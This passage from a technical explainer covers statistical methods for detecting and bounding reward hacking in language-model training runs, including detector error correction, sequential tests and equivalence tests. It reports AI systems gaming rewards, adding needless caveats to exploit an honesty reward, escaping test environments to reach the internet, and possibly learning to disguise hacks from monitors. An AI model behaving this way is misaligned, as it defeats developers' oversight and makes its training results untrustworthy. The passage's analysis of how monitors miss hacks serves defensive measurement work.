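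According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing training environments faster than its automated review and human reviewers could handle. In April 2026 it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration, and it reinstated those only after repairing them. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

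The 10% figure counts environments rather than episodes and includes faults unrelated to hacking, so it can't be converted into a hack rate. It does bear on the prior probability of a loophole, and a developer with similar environments should not start by assuming that nearly all of them are sound. Anthropic adds that its detection misses some flawed environments, so the true share may be higher than the flagged share.

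### Estimating the hack rate from the share flagged

A developer who can't review every flag can still estimate the hack rate from the share of transcripts flagged. The flagged share q is the sum of the real hacks caught and the false alarms:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who derived it:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* writes the formula in terms of specificity, which is 1 − f. The formula fails when the detector flags hacks and honest episodes at the same rate (s = f), because its flags then carry no information about the hack rate.

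Correcting for detector errors can raise or lower the estimated rate. *A framework for the design, implementation, and evaluation of output-based surveillance systems* cites a survey of a tapeworm in Poland in which 16.5% of tests were positive but the corrected prevalence was 18.6%, because the test missed more infections than it falsely reported. For a detector with a sensitivity of 87% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the flagged share exceeds the true hack rate when that rate is below about 28%.

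Suppose a detector that flags 87% of transcripts with hacks and 5% of those without flags 275 of 5,000 random transcripts, or 5.5%. The estimated hack rate is (5.5% − 5%) / (87% − 5%), or 0.61%. Its standard error from sampling alone is about 0.39 percentage points, so the 95% interval includes zero and extends up to about 1.4%. If the detector had flagged only 4.9%, the estimate would have been negative, which is consistent with no hacks.

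The estimate also depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If that rate is really 5.5%, the estimated hack rate falls to zero, and if it is 4.5%, the estimate doubles to 1.2%. MALT contains 1,014 transcripts that people have confirmed as benign. Even if a developer used all of them to measure a false-positive rate of 5%, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points, more than the hack rate in this example. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out that the method needs unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy for the application at hand. A false-positive rate measured on MALT may not hold for different training environments.

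Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable when it is important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is on average. This is roughly the difference between claims A and B. But auditors estimate the average well only when the behaviour is not much rarer than false alarms.

Anthropic used a classifier to search its training data for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. In the most common form, the model reasoned that the tests would not check. Across five models and three stages of training, the classifier flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes. If its false-positive rate were 1.5% and its sensitivity 80%, a flagged share of 2.5% would correspond to a true rate of about 1.3%. Anthropic estimated that a more serious behaviour, in which Mythos 5 justified reckless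 or dishonest acts by reasoning that the environment was simulated, occurred in 0.025% of training episodes. For behaviour that rare, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would produce two false alarms for every real case.

### How veterinarians show that a herd is free of disease

Veterinary epidemiologists have long faced a similar problem. A country that exports livestock may have to show that its herds are free of a disease, although the available test misses some infected animals and nobody can test them all. They begin by choosing a design prevalence, the lowest share of infected animals that the survey must be able to detect. They then calculate the herd sensitivity, which is the probability of at least one positive test if the herd is infected at that level. For a large herd it is

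herd sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s·p)^n

where p is the design prevalence and n the number of animals tested. If it reaches 95% and every test is negative, the epidemiologist can reject the hypothesis that the herd is infected at the design prevalence or above. This is the bound from the start of this section, but with p fixed in advance and n chosen to fit.

*Estimated Prevalence of Caprine Paratuberculosis in Boer Goat Herds in Missouri, USA* assumes a blood test with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 99%. With a design prevalence of 5%, a perfect test would require sampling 59 goats from a large herd, while this test requires 91. The imperfect specificity is a bigger problem, because an uninfected herd has a 60% chance of producing at least one positive result among the 91 goats.

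One solution is to follow up every positive with a more accurate test, as when a developer has a person read every flagged transcript. Another is to allow some positives. In this example, an epidemiologist could test 220 goats and declare the herd free of infection if no more than four were positive. A herd infected at the design prevalence would pass about 4% of the time, and an uninfected one about 93% of the time. Developers can use the second method when they have too many flags to review, but it requires many more transcripts when the design hack rate is far below the false-positive rate.

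Disease surveys usually have two stages, because infection clusters in herds just as hacking clusters in environments. The epidemiologist samples herds, tests some animals in each, and sets a design prevalence at both levels. In the earlier example, where 1% of environments had a loophole that the model exploited in 10% of episodes, a developer who checked 25 episodes per environment needed 322 environments for a 95% chance of seeing a hack. If the detector is imperfect, the number of environments needed also depends on the detector's sensitivity and on whether its misses are independent, even if a person reviews the flags without error.

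| Sensitivity | Environments needed if misses are independent | Environments needed if the detector misses every use of a loophole or none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 322 | 322 |
| 87% | 333 | 370 |
| 50% | 414 | 644 |

If the misses are independent across episodes, a weak detector reduces statistical power only a little, because it has several chances to detect hacking in the same environment. If it can't detect an exploit at all, more episodes from that environment don't help, and halving the sensitivity doubles the number of environments needed. The clock example seems closer to the second case, since the monitor's explanation did not reflect what the code did.

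Epidemiologists also allow for new infections after a survey. Similarly, a clean search early in a run becomes weaker evidence as the developer changes the environments. Suppose a developer initially sees a 50% chance that some environment has a loophole. A clean search with 95% sensitivity lowers the probability to 4.8%. If the developer then adds environments that together have a 2% chance of introducing another loophole, the probability rises to 6.7%.

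### Reading the unflagged transcripts

Reviewing the flagged transcripts shows how many flags were false, but not how many hacks the detector missed. To estimate the number missed, people must read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

In the run of 51,200 episodes, the detector flags about 2,600, of which 44 are real hacks, and leaves about 48,600 unflagged. If a person reads 300 random unflagged transcripts and finds no hacks, the 95% upper bound on the hack rate among unflagged transcripts is 1%, which allows for more than 480 missed hacks. If the person reads 5,000 and finds none, the upper bound falls to 27 missed hacks. At that bound, the detector caught 44 of 71 hacks, so its sensitivity in this run is at least 62% with 95% confidence. This estimate comes from the run the claim is about, not from a benchmark. However, the bound is too optimistic if the person found no hacks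 only because they were hard to recognise.

When sampling transcripts below the threshold, a developer can oversample the higher scores, provided that the sample includes some transcripts from the bottom of the range and the estimate weights each score range by the number of transcripts in it. High suspicion scores can help a reader find misbehaviour. In an experiment by Anthropic, an automated auditing agent surfaced only one of three models built to commit sabotage, and a person found the signal for the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest suspicion scores. But reading only the transcripts just below the threshold could miss hacks, because a detector that completely fails to recognise a hack may give it the lowest possible score, as o4-mini did with the altered clock. METR also found that its monitors rarely gave intermediate scores.

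METR's MALT shows how much bad behaviour can remain in transcripts that nobody has flagged. Besides the runs that people reviewed, it contains 8,229 that METR presumes are benign because it detected no bad behaviour in them. From its manual reviews, METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong, which would be about 490 runs. METR had found and labelled at most 184 unprompted examples, so if the estimate is right, its search found little more than a quarter of the unprompted behaviour in the collection. The errors may involve any behaviour METR looked for, including giving up early, so they are not all reward hacks.

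### Anthropic's search for unauthorised internet access

Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity incidents is an unusually large published search of this kind. Anthropic was searching for unauthorised internet access rather than reward hacking. The incidents arose in evaluations, but the later, larger scan also covered reinforcement learning transcripts.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic used AI agents for the search and within a day identified three incidents, involving six runs in total.

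The search had left out a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. It scanned them and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The original search missed this incident because the transcript was never run through the detector. Omitting a transcript has the same effect on a negative claim as misclassifying it, since the chance of finding an incident is the share of relevant transcripts searched multiplied by the detector's sensitivity on them.

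Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these included all those of its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations outside cybersecurity, reinforcement learning environments and the logs of subagents. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

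The four incidents Anthropic already knew of served as positive controls, and the scan found all of them. If its sensitivity is s, it would find all four with probability s^4, which falls to 5% when s is 47%. The 95% lower bound on the sensitivity is therefore only 47%. At that sensitivity, the scan would miss all of four further incidents with a probability of 0.53^4, or about 8%, and all of five with a probability of about 4%. At the 5% level, the result is therefore compatible with up to four undiscovered incidents.

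This reading is pessimistic because it assumes the lowest plausible sensitivity. If every sensitivity from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the scan would have a 1 in 6 chance of missing one further incident, and about a 5% chance of missing both if there were two. On either reading, the scan is good evidence against dozens of incidents as severe as the known ones, but weak evidence against one or two.

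However, both calculations treat the four incidents as independent and typical, which is doubtful because all four occurred in misconfigured environments built by the same evaluation partner. If a scan that finds one such incident will find them all, the four provide little more evidence than one. With a single independent success, the lower bound on sensitivity is 5%.

Known cases are also likely to be easier to find than unknown ones. The July search found three of them and a later scan found the fourth, so whatever made them visible then probably did so again. Anthropic also knew what they looked like when it designed the larger scan. An incident that left no recognisable address in the transcript could have escaped every scan. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* raises a similar concern about its own successful audits, which mainly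 involved hacks that left visible traces, such as repeated words or templates. Subtler hacks may need other methods.

A larger set of known cases doesn't remove this bias. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real environments known to be hackable from earlier runs or quality review. Transcripts from this model could provide many more positive controls for a reward-hacking detector, but they would contain no examples of the kinds of loophole that both Anthropic's monitoring and its reviewers had missed.

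Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would not have helped much here. If the first stage had wrongly discarded ten incidents among some 472 million transcripts, a random sample of 100,000 would have had only a 0.2% chance of including any of them. A better check is to have people who have not seen the detector's instructions write or stage many kinds of incidents and mix them into the transcripts. If the scan found all of 59 independent planted cases, its sensitivity on cases like those would be at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

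Internet access usually leaves an address in the transcript, so a first-stage filter that needs little compute could discard 98% of the material. Reward hacks are harder to filter for because they leave no common trace. A filter built for one kind, such as hard-coded answers, may discard others, such as invented legal citations.

### Training against the detector

A detector's sensitivity can also change during a run, especially if the developer uses it to set the reward. Suppose a run would otherwise contain 1,000 hacks, of which the detector would flag 900, and the developer penalises every flagged episode. The other 100 hacks still earn reward. If training removes 99% of the detectable hacks and none of the others, 109 hacks remain, and the detector flags nine of them. Its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 8%, so a developer who still assumed 90% would estimate that only ten hacks remained.

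In this example, training has only removed the hacks that the detector could catch, and the model has learned nothing new about the detector. A model could also learn to disguise its hacks or to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid training on that reasoning because it is concerned that doing so would teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. It also modified a classifier it had built to catch attempts to escape from training environments, to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier.

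Falling sensitivity can also hide a trend. *From case counts to probability sampling* notes that the Rogan-Gladen estimator is unbiased in large samples if the test's characteristics stay constant. If the true hack rate rises from 2% to 4% while the sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%, the detector catches hacks in 1.6% of episodes both before and after the change, and the run appears stable. A developer can guard against this by keeping a second detector that never affects the reward and measuring the sensitivity of both on hacks that people found in transcripts from late in the run.

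## Watching for hacking while the run is under way

Each training step changes the model and makes successful hacks more likely, so a developer who monitors a run is sampling from a changing population even if the detector stays the same. A clean stretch of episodes therefore puts an upper bound on the hack rate only for the checkpoints it covers.

### How a rare hack grows

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact formula for how one training step changes the average level T of a trait:

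ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

Here, s is an episode's score for the trait, such as 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, and ω is the factor by which the step changes the probability of that episode. The covariance is positive if the step makes episodes with the trait more likely. The last term accounts for changes in the scoring, and is zero if the score depends only on the transcript. This formula is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next.

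For a hack rate p, the formula reduces to

Δp = p(1 − p)(w_h − w_c)

where w_h and w_c are the average values of ω for episodes with and without a hack. Each step then multiplies the odds of a hack, p/(1 − p), by w_h/w_c. If this ratio stays constant, hacking grows like compound interest and remains rare for much of the time it takes to become dominant.

Suppose hacks start at 0.01% of episodes and each step multiplies their odds by 1.1. The hack rate reaches 2% after about 56 steps and 50% after about 97. A reader who checks 26 of the 256 episodes in each of the first 40 steps has about a one in three chance of finding no hacks. If they find none, the zero-event bound on the average rate over those steps is 0.29%. That bound is correct, since the true average is 0.11%, but the rate is 0.45% by step 40 and 17% by step 80.

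Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a model with half a billion parameters answering multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so the training favoured deference even though the reward did not directly depend on it. The covariance closely tracked the measured change.

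Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) also examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo, which tests AI systems for scheming, published it in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that measures the training pressures behind a change in a trait's rate. The aim is to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common so that developers can remove them. For reward hacking, this would mean fixing the environments that reward it instead of only counting the hacks.

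Measuring the covariance doesn't solve the problem of rare hacks. If a sample contains no hacks, s is zero for every episode, so the estimated covariance is zero even if the training step changed the probability of hacking. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has looked into estimating hack probabilities too small to observe and using changes in them to tell whether a model is on track to learn a hack. It says these estimates are difficult because so many different texts can be hacks.

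A low starting rate can also rise sharply during training. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned training data to teach two models to call an outside tool controlled by an attacker. Before reinforcement learning, the attack succeeded in 0% to 0.2% of cases. The tool gave correct answers, so calling it earned more reward than the models' own attempts. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the attack succeeded in 40% to 98% of cases on inputs like those in training. At a rate of 0.2%, a sample of 299 episodes taken before the run would have had a 55% chance of containing no successful attacks.

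### When hacking takes off

In the experiment with the `run_tests()` loophole, the four-billion-parameter model took about 80 to 100 steps to discover the hack, so a developer who stopped checking after 50 steps could easily have missed it. The step at which hacking begins also depends on how onset is defined. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking set the threshold at 2% of episodes, or about five per step in a run with 256 episodes per step. In the compound-interest example, the run would contain about 50 hacks by the time it reached that threshold.

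A developer may see other signs of hacking before finding any hacks. In *Countdown-Code*, when cheating began, the true reward (the score for puzzles the model had really solved) levelled off for two models and fell for two others. A developer with a trustworthy measure of success that doesn't affect training can therefore watch for a training reward that keeps rising while real success does not. This sign is not conclusive, because real success also levels off when a model has learned all it can.

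EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning in which models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Developers would benefit from knowing before a run which loopholes are likely to matter.

When a language model judges the answers, a developer can predict this from exposure, the expected number of rewarded hacks per step in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues:

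exposure = responses per step × rate of the pattern × share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose a model answers with a lone opening bracket in 2% of 256 responses per step. One judge in the study accepted such answers on 63% of problems, which would give an exposure of 3.2 rewarded hacks per step. Another accepted them on 13%, for an exposure of 0.7. The pattern a judge accepts most often may not have the highest exposure, because the model may hardly ever produce it.

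Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take off had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest starting rate in only two. Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before ten further runs. They named the right pattern in three of the four runs where a rule blocked one pattern, and in all six runs with only two added patterns.

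Exposure also predicts when exploitation begins. In all nine of the further runs with a correct prediction, exploitation began within the predicted 90% window. In the six runs with only two added patterns, it began after 62% to 73% of the predicted number of steps. A developer who uses these predictions to schedule checks should start checking well before the predicted step.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its safety. The judge that accepted the bracket on 63% of problems classified answers more accurately than the other judge (97.9% compared with 93.3%), yet models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the other judge in one of three.

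The method's main weakness is that it covers only patterns someone has thought to test. Lyu and colleagues used 14 known families of worthless answers. Before they added such answers to the model's training data, only 19 of its 174,760 responses fit any family. Even if a judge accepted every such response, the exposure would be below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any pattern that took off first in the main runs. The experiment therefore shows which of several known loopholes a model will exploit first, but provides much less evidence about hacks nobody anticipated.

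### Why repeated looks inflate error

Since hacking can begin at any point, a developer has to check many times, and each check adds another chance of error. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of episodes even when nothing is wrong, and the developer reviews the flags after every ten steps, or 2,560 episodes. The expected number of false flags per review is 2.6. If six or more flags trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 4.6% in one review, but the chance of at least one over 20 reviews is 61%.

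Checking the results repeatedly can also make a developer too likely to declare a run clean. As in the earlier example, extending a test from 299 episodes to 473 after one hack gives a 7.6% chance of passing a model whose true hacking rate is 1%. If the developer can extend the test again, to 628 episodes after a second hack, the chance rises to 9.3%. With no limit on extensions, it approaches 100%.

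Changing the pass criterion after seeing a hack raises the error rate. Someone who requires 299 clean episodes can look at the first 100 or 200 without affecting the error rate, because an early look doesn't give the run another way to pass.

A simple precaution against false alarms is to require two alarms in a row, as Lyu and colleagues did with their tests every ten steps. If each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 tests would be 26%, but the chance of two in a row would be only about 0.3%. These figures assume that the tests are independent, which is optimistic because each used the same problems. Waiting for a second alarm delays detection by at least one test.

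### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for situations in which observations arrive one at a time. Suppose a developer wants to decide whether a checkpoint's hack rate is 0.1% or 1%, with a 5% chance of error in either case. The developer keeps a running score, which starts at zero:

- For each clean episode, add ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.00905.
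- For each hack, subtract ln(0.01/0.001), or about 2.303.
- Accept the lower rate if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.944.
- Accept the higher rate if the score falls to −2.944.

Reaching the upper limit takes about 325 clean episodes (2.944/0.00905), and each hack adds about 254 more (2.303/0.00905). A single hack is never enough to reach a decision. The table gives the limits in whole episodes.

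| Hacks so far | Clean episodes needed to accept 0.1% | Accept 1% if clean episodes number at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 580 | – |
| 2 | 835 | 183 |
| 3 | 1,089 | 437 |
| 4 | 1,344 | 692 |

A test with a fixed sample size needs 628 episodes for the same error rates, and accepts the lower rate if at most two are hacks. The sequential test takes about 415 episodes on average if the true rate is 0.1% and about 250 if it is 1%. If the model never hacks, the sequential test always ends after 326 episodes.

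Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply a sequential test of this kind to evaluations of dangerous capabilities in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026 workshop). They report that when the capability is truly absent, the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees. A training run produces its episodes anyway, so there the test reduces the number of transcripts to read and lets a developer act sooner.

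The test compares only two hack rates, so accepting the lower one doesn't prove that the true rate is 0.1%. If a model hacked at a constant rate of 0.39%, the test would still accept the lower rate about 56% of the time. If the detector catches only half of hacks, the test requires about 650 clean episodes instead of 325.

Wald's limits are approximations, and in this example the chance of passing a model that hacks in 1% of episodes is slightly above 5%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) uses a limit of ln(1/0.05) instead, which raises the requirement from 326 to 332 clean episodes but guarantees that this chance is at most 5%. The guarantee holds even if episodes aren't independent, as long as the chance of a hack in each episode, given everything that happened before, is at least 1%.

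Clustering can still violate this condition, because a clean episode makes a hack less likely in the next episode from the same environment. A developer should therefore draw each episode in the test from a different environment where possible.

Singh's guarantee also ends with the test, so it doesn't rule out a model that behaves well until it passes and then changes. Singh is mainly concerned with deliberate adversaries, but reinforcement learning can produce such a change without any intent to deceive. In the run of 51,200 episodes, 326 clean episodes make up less than a step and a half, so a pass at the start doesn't guarantee clean behavior at step 100.

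### Spending an error budget

When developers know roughly when they will check, they can divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the checks. In the example with 20 reviews of 2,560 episodes each, an overall probability of 5% allows 0.25% for each review. The developer would then raise the alarm at nine flags instead of six, and the chance of any false alarm over the run would fall from 61% to below 3%. A review would still raise the alarm 89% of the time if the rate of flags rose to 0.5%.

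The same approach fixes the test that moved from 299 to 473 episodes. The developer can give the model two chances to pass, allowing about a 2.5% chance of error for each. The model passes if it has no hacks in 368 episodes, or one hack in 497. A model with a true hacking rate of 1% then has just under a 5% chance of passing overall.

An error-spending function makes the schedule more flexible. For example, a developer could decide in advance to spend the 5% in proportion to progress through the run, so that the checks can use up to a total of 1.25% by step 50 of 200 and 2.5% by step 100. The number of checks can change, but the calculation no longer holds if their timing depends on the results, as when a developer checks more often because hacks have started to appear.

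### Bounds that hold at every moment

A confidence sequence removes the need for a schedule. It gives an interval after every episode, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. A developer can look at any time and stop for any reason.

One method starts with a beta distribution over possible hack rates, with parameters *a* and *b* fixed in advance. After k hacks in n episodes, it rules out a rate p if

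B(a + k, b + n − k) / [B(a, b) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)] ≥ 20

where B is the beta function. The ratio compares the probability of the results averaged over the starting distribution with their probability at rate p. If p is the true rate, the ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar. Such a gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. This is also the reason that Singh's test permits constant checking.

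The bounds are wider because they allow looks at any time. The table uses a = 1 and b = 100, which puts most of the starting distribution on rates of a few percent or less.

| Result | Ordinary 95% upper bound | Upper end of the confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| No hacks in 300 episodes | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| One hack in 300 episodes | 1.57% | 2.2% |
| No hacks in 3,000 episodes | 0.10% | 0.21% |

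A developer who will check the results only once should use the ordinary bound. The confidence sequence is better when someone watches the results throughout the test and may stop early.

This method assumes a constant hack rate, so it suits repeated tests of one saved checkpoint better than a run in progress. Other confidence sequences allow the rate to vary and bound its average up to the current step. But an average over 100 steps can remain low even after the rate has risen sharply in the last two steps.

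### Detecting a change

Change detection is designed for a rate that starts low and rises at an unknown time. The standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, uses the same step sizes as Wald's test with the signs reversed. Each hack adds 2.303 to the score and each clean episode subtracts 0.00905, but the score never falls below zero. The developer raises the alarm when the score reaches a chosen limit.

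The floor at zero keeps a long clean stretch from offsetting later hacks. Without the floor, a developer who kept adding up Wald's score would have about 90 points in favour of the lower rate after 10,000 clean episodes. If the hack rate then jumped to 1%, the score would take about 6,600 more episodes on average to reach the opposite limit.

With a limit of 8, four hacks trigger the alarm if there are at most 133 clean episodes between the first and the last, and five hacks trigger it if there are at most 388. At a constant hack rate of 0.1%, a false alarm takes about 930,000 episodes on average, so a run of 51,200 has roughly a 5% chance of one. If the rate jumps from zero to 1%, the alarm comes after about 560 episodes on average, or just over two steps.

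The delay depends on how many episodes the developer reads. Reading only a tenth of them extends the delay from two steps to about 22. In the compound-interest example, hacking takes about 48 steps to grow from 1% of episodes to 50%, so the longer delay would use up nearly half the time available to intervene.

The method also assumes that the detector's sensitivity stays constant, so the detector should not be used in training. Hu, Ward and colleagues warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that a monitor that affects the reward may stop detecting hacking later in a run.

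### Three days of training undone

Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training. It has since built tools to monitor its training runs. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of all environments before and during runs.

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic attributes this to environments whose prompts did include one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward intended to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model learned this behaviour, and changed the environments to prevent it from returning.

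Both signs were visible side effects of training that a check for altered test files would not catch. A developer who counts only predefined hacks could miss them, so it makes sense to also track unfamiliar habits, especially when they spread to tasks where they serve no purpose.

The main text of Anthropic's account gives no hack rate, number of episodes or detector accuracy for the three days. It also omits how often anyone had checked the run and what threshold, if any, triggered the rollback. The incident shows that Anthropic's monitoring can catch hacking early enough to undo it, but not how much hacking the monitoring would usually miss or how long detection would usually take.

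A developer choosing a checkpoint to resume from can miss hacking that is still too rare to detect. Suppose a developer stops a run when 2% of episodes contain a hack, and the odds of hacking have grown by 10% per step. Fifty steps earlier the rate was about 0.017%, and a sample of 299 episodes from that checkpoint would have had a 95% chance of containing no hacks. If the developer resumed from there without repairing the environments, hacking would return to 2% after 50 steps. Anthropic's changes to the environments therefore probably mattered more than the exact checkpoint it chose. To test whether the changes worked, a developer would need to monitor the resumed run for longer than hacking originally took to appear.

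## Showing that a run is as clean as a baseline

A developer who repairs an environment and resumes training will want to show that the new run is as clean as one that never had the loophole (claim D). Researchers often support such a claim by reporting that a test found no significant difference, the mistake Altman and Bland described in clinical trials.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

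Suppose the true hack rate is 1% in the baseline run and 2% in the new run, and the developer checks 200 random episodes from each. On average, the baseline sample will contain two hacks and the new sample four. Under the usual normal approximation, a one-sided test at the 5% level has about 21% power to detect the difference. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for such small counts, has about 9%. Although the hack rate doubled, the developer would therefore report no significant difference about 79% of the time with the first test and 91% with the second.

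A developer who hopes for a non-significant result is more likely to get one with a smaller sample or a stricter significance level. At the 1% level, the power in this example falls from 21% to 7%. A strict level protects against false alarms, but the more serious error here is missing a real increase.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

The solution is to reverse the null hypothesis. The developer chooses an equivalence margin δ, the largest difference between the two hack rates that does not matter. The null hypothesis is then that the new run's rate exceeds the baseline's by δ or more. The developer rejects it, and the run passes, if the 95% upper confidence bound on the difference is below δ. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

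An equivalence test also requires that the new run's rate is not lower than the baseline's by δ or more. The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure, which Donald Schuirmann of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analysed in 1987. He compared it with an older way of approving generic drugs, which accepted two products as equivalent if a test found no significant difference and had 80% power to detect a difference of 20%. If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the procedure declares equivalence when both of these hold:

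(d − δ) / SE < −1.645 and (d + δ) / SE > 1.645

Each test has a 5% chance of error. Running two tests requires no correction, because the true difference cannot be both above δ and below −δ. Rearranging the inequalities gives the confidence-interval form, which counts the two rates as equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves 5% at each end, matching the error rate of each test.

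The table applies these rules with a margin of half a percentage point.

| Episodes per arm | Hacks in new run and baseline | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 and 2 | −1.6 to 1.6 | No | No | No |
| 5,000 | 52 and 48 | −0.25 to 0.41 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 | 30 and 60 | −0.91 to −0.29 | Yes | Yes | No |
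| 50,000 | 600 and 500 | 0.09 to 0.31 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first row the observed rates are identical, but the new run's true rate could still be 1.6 points higher. In the last row the new run is almost certainly worse, but by an amount the developer had agreed to ignore. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar case, where one way of running models as agents made a statistically significant difference to their safety scores, but the difference was smaller than the two-point margin.

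A safety claim usually needs only non-inferiority, since it doesn't matter if the run is cleaner than the baseline. An equivalence test is useful if an unexpectedly low rate would be suspicious, for example because the detector might have failed.

### How many episodes the tests need

If both runs have a true hack rate of p, the number of episodes per arm is about

n = (z_α + z)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

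with z_α = 1.645. For 80% power, z is 0.842 for non-inferiority and 1.282 for equivalence. The second value is higher because the data must pass both tests. To fail at most 20% of the time overall, the developer can allow each test only a 10% chance of failure.

If both runs have a reward hacking rate of 1% and the margin is half a percentage point, a non-inferiority test needs about 4,900 episodes per arm and an equivalence test about 6,800. If the new run's rate is a quarter of a point higher, which is still within the margin, the non-inferiority test needs about 22,000 episodes per arm, because it has to distinguish a difference of a quarter of a point from one of half a point.

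An imperfect detector makes the two runs look more alike. With sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, a true difference of δ appears as a difference of (s − f)δ in the share of flagged episodes. A detector that misses half the hacks in both runs halves the difference, so a developer who kept the original margin would accept true differences up to twice as large as intended. With a sensitivity of 87% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the half-point margin shrinks to 0.41 points, and the false alarms add noise. Showing non-inferiority then takes about 40,000 episodes per arm, or about 5,600 if people review the flags and remove every false alarm.

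Testing both models on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, which then depends on how often one model hacks and the other does not. If each model hacks in 1% of episodes and half of those hacks fall on the same tasks, the models differ on 1% of tasks, and showing non-inferiority takes about 2,500 tasks instead of 4,900.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Amogh Singh, 2026) uses this paired method to calculate how many test questions are needed to show that a compressed model is as accurate as the original. At a typical rate of disagreement on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the paper calculates 2,164 questions for a margin of two points and 8,656 for one point, since halving the margin quadruples the number needed. The calculation uses a z-value of 0.842 where an equivalence test requires 1.282, so these sample sizes give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%.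 Reaching 80% takes about 39% more questions, or roughly 3,000 for the two-point margin.

### Choosing a margin

The margin should depend on the consequences of a difference that large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses two percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. It adds that a fixed margin means different things at different starting values. This matters for hack rates because two points may be a small change from 30%, but would allow a baseline of 1% to triple.

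In a training run of 51,200 episodes, a margin of half a percentage point allows 256 extra hacks. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the model had earned between 234 and 804 rewards from a hack before exploiting it heavily, so even half a point may be too wide a margin if all the extra hacks are of one kind and earn rewards.

Some researchers derive the margin from their measurements instead. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares two ways of reading a model's internal states, sets its margin at twice a tolerance observed in its data. This can keep a study from requiring more precision than its measurements allow, but it gives no reason to think a difference of that size is harmless.

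A relative margin, such as half the baseline rate, avoids the problem of a fixed margin that is large compared with the rate. But it becomes expensive as the rate falls:

| Baseline hack rate | Margin | Episodes per arm for non-inferiority | Episodes per arm for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 points | 4,900 | 6,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 49,400 | 68,400 |
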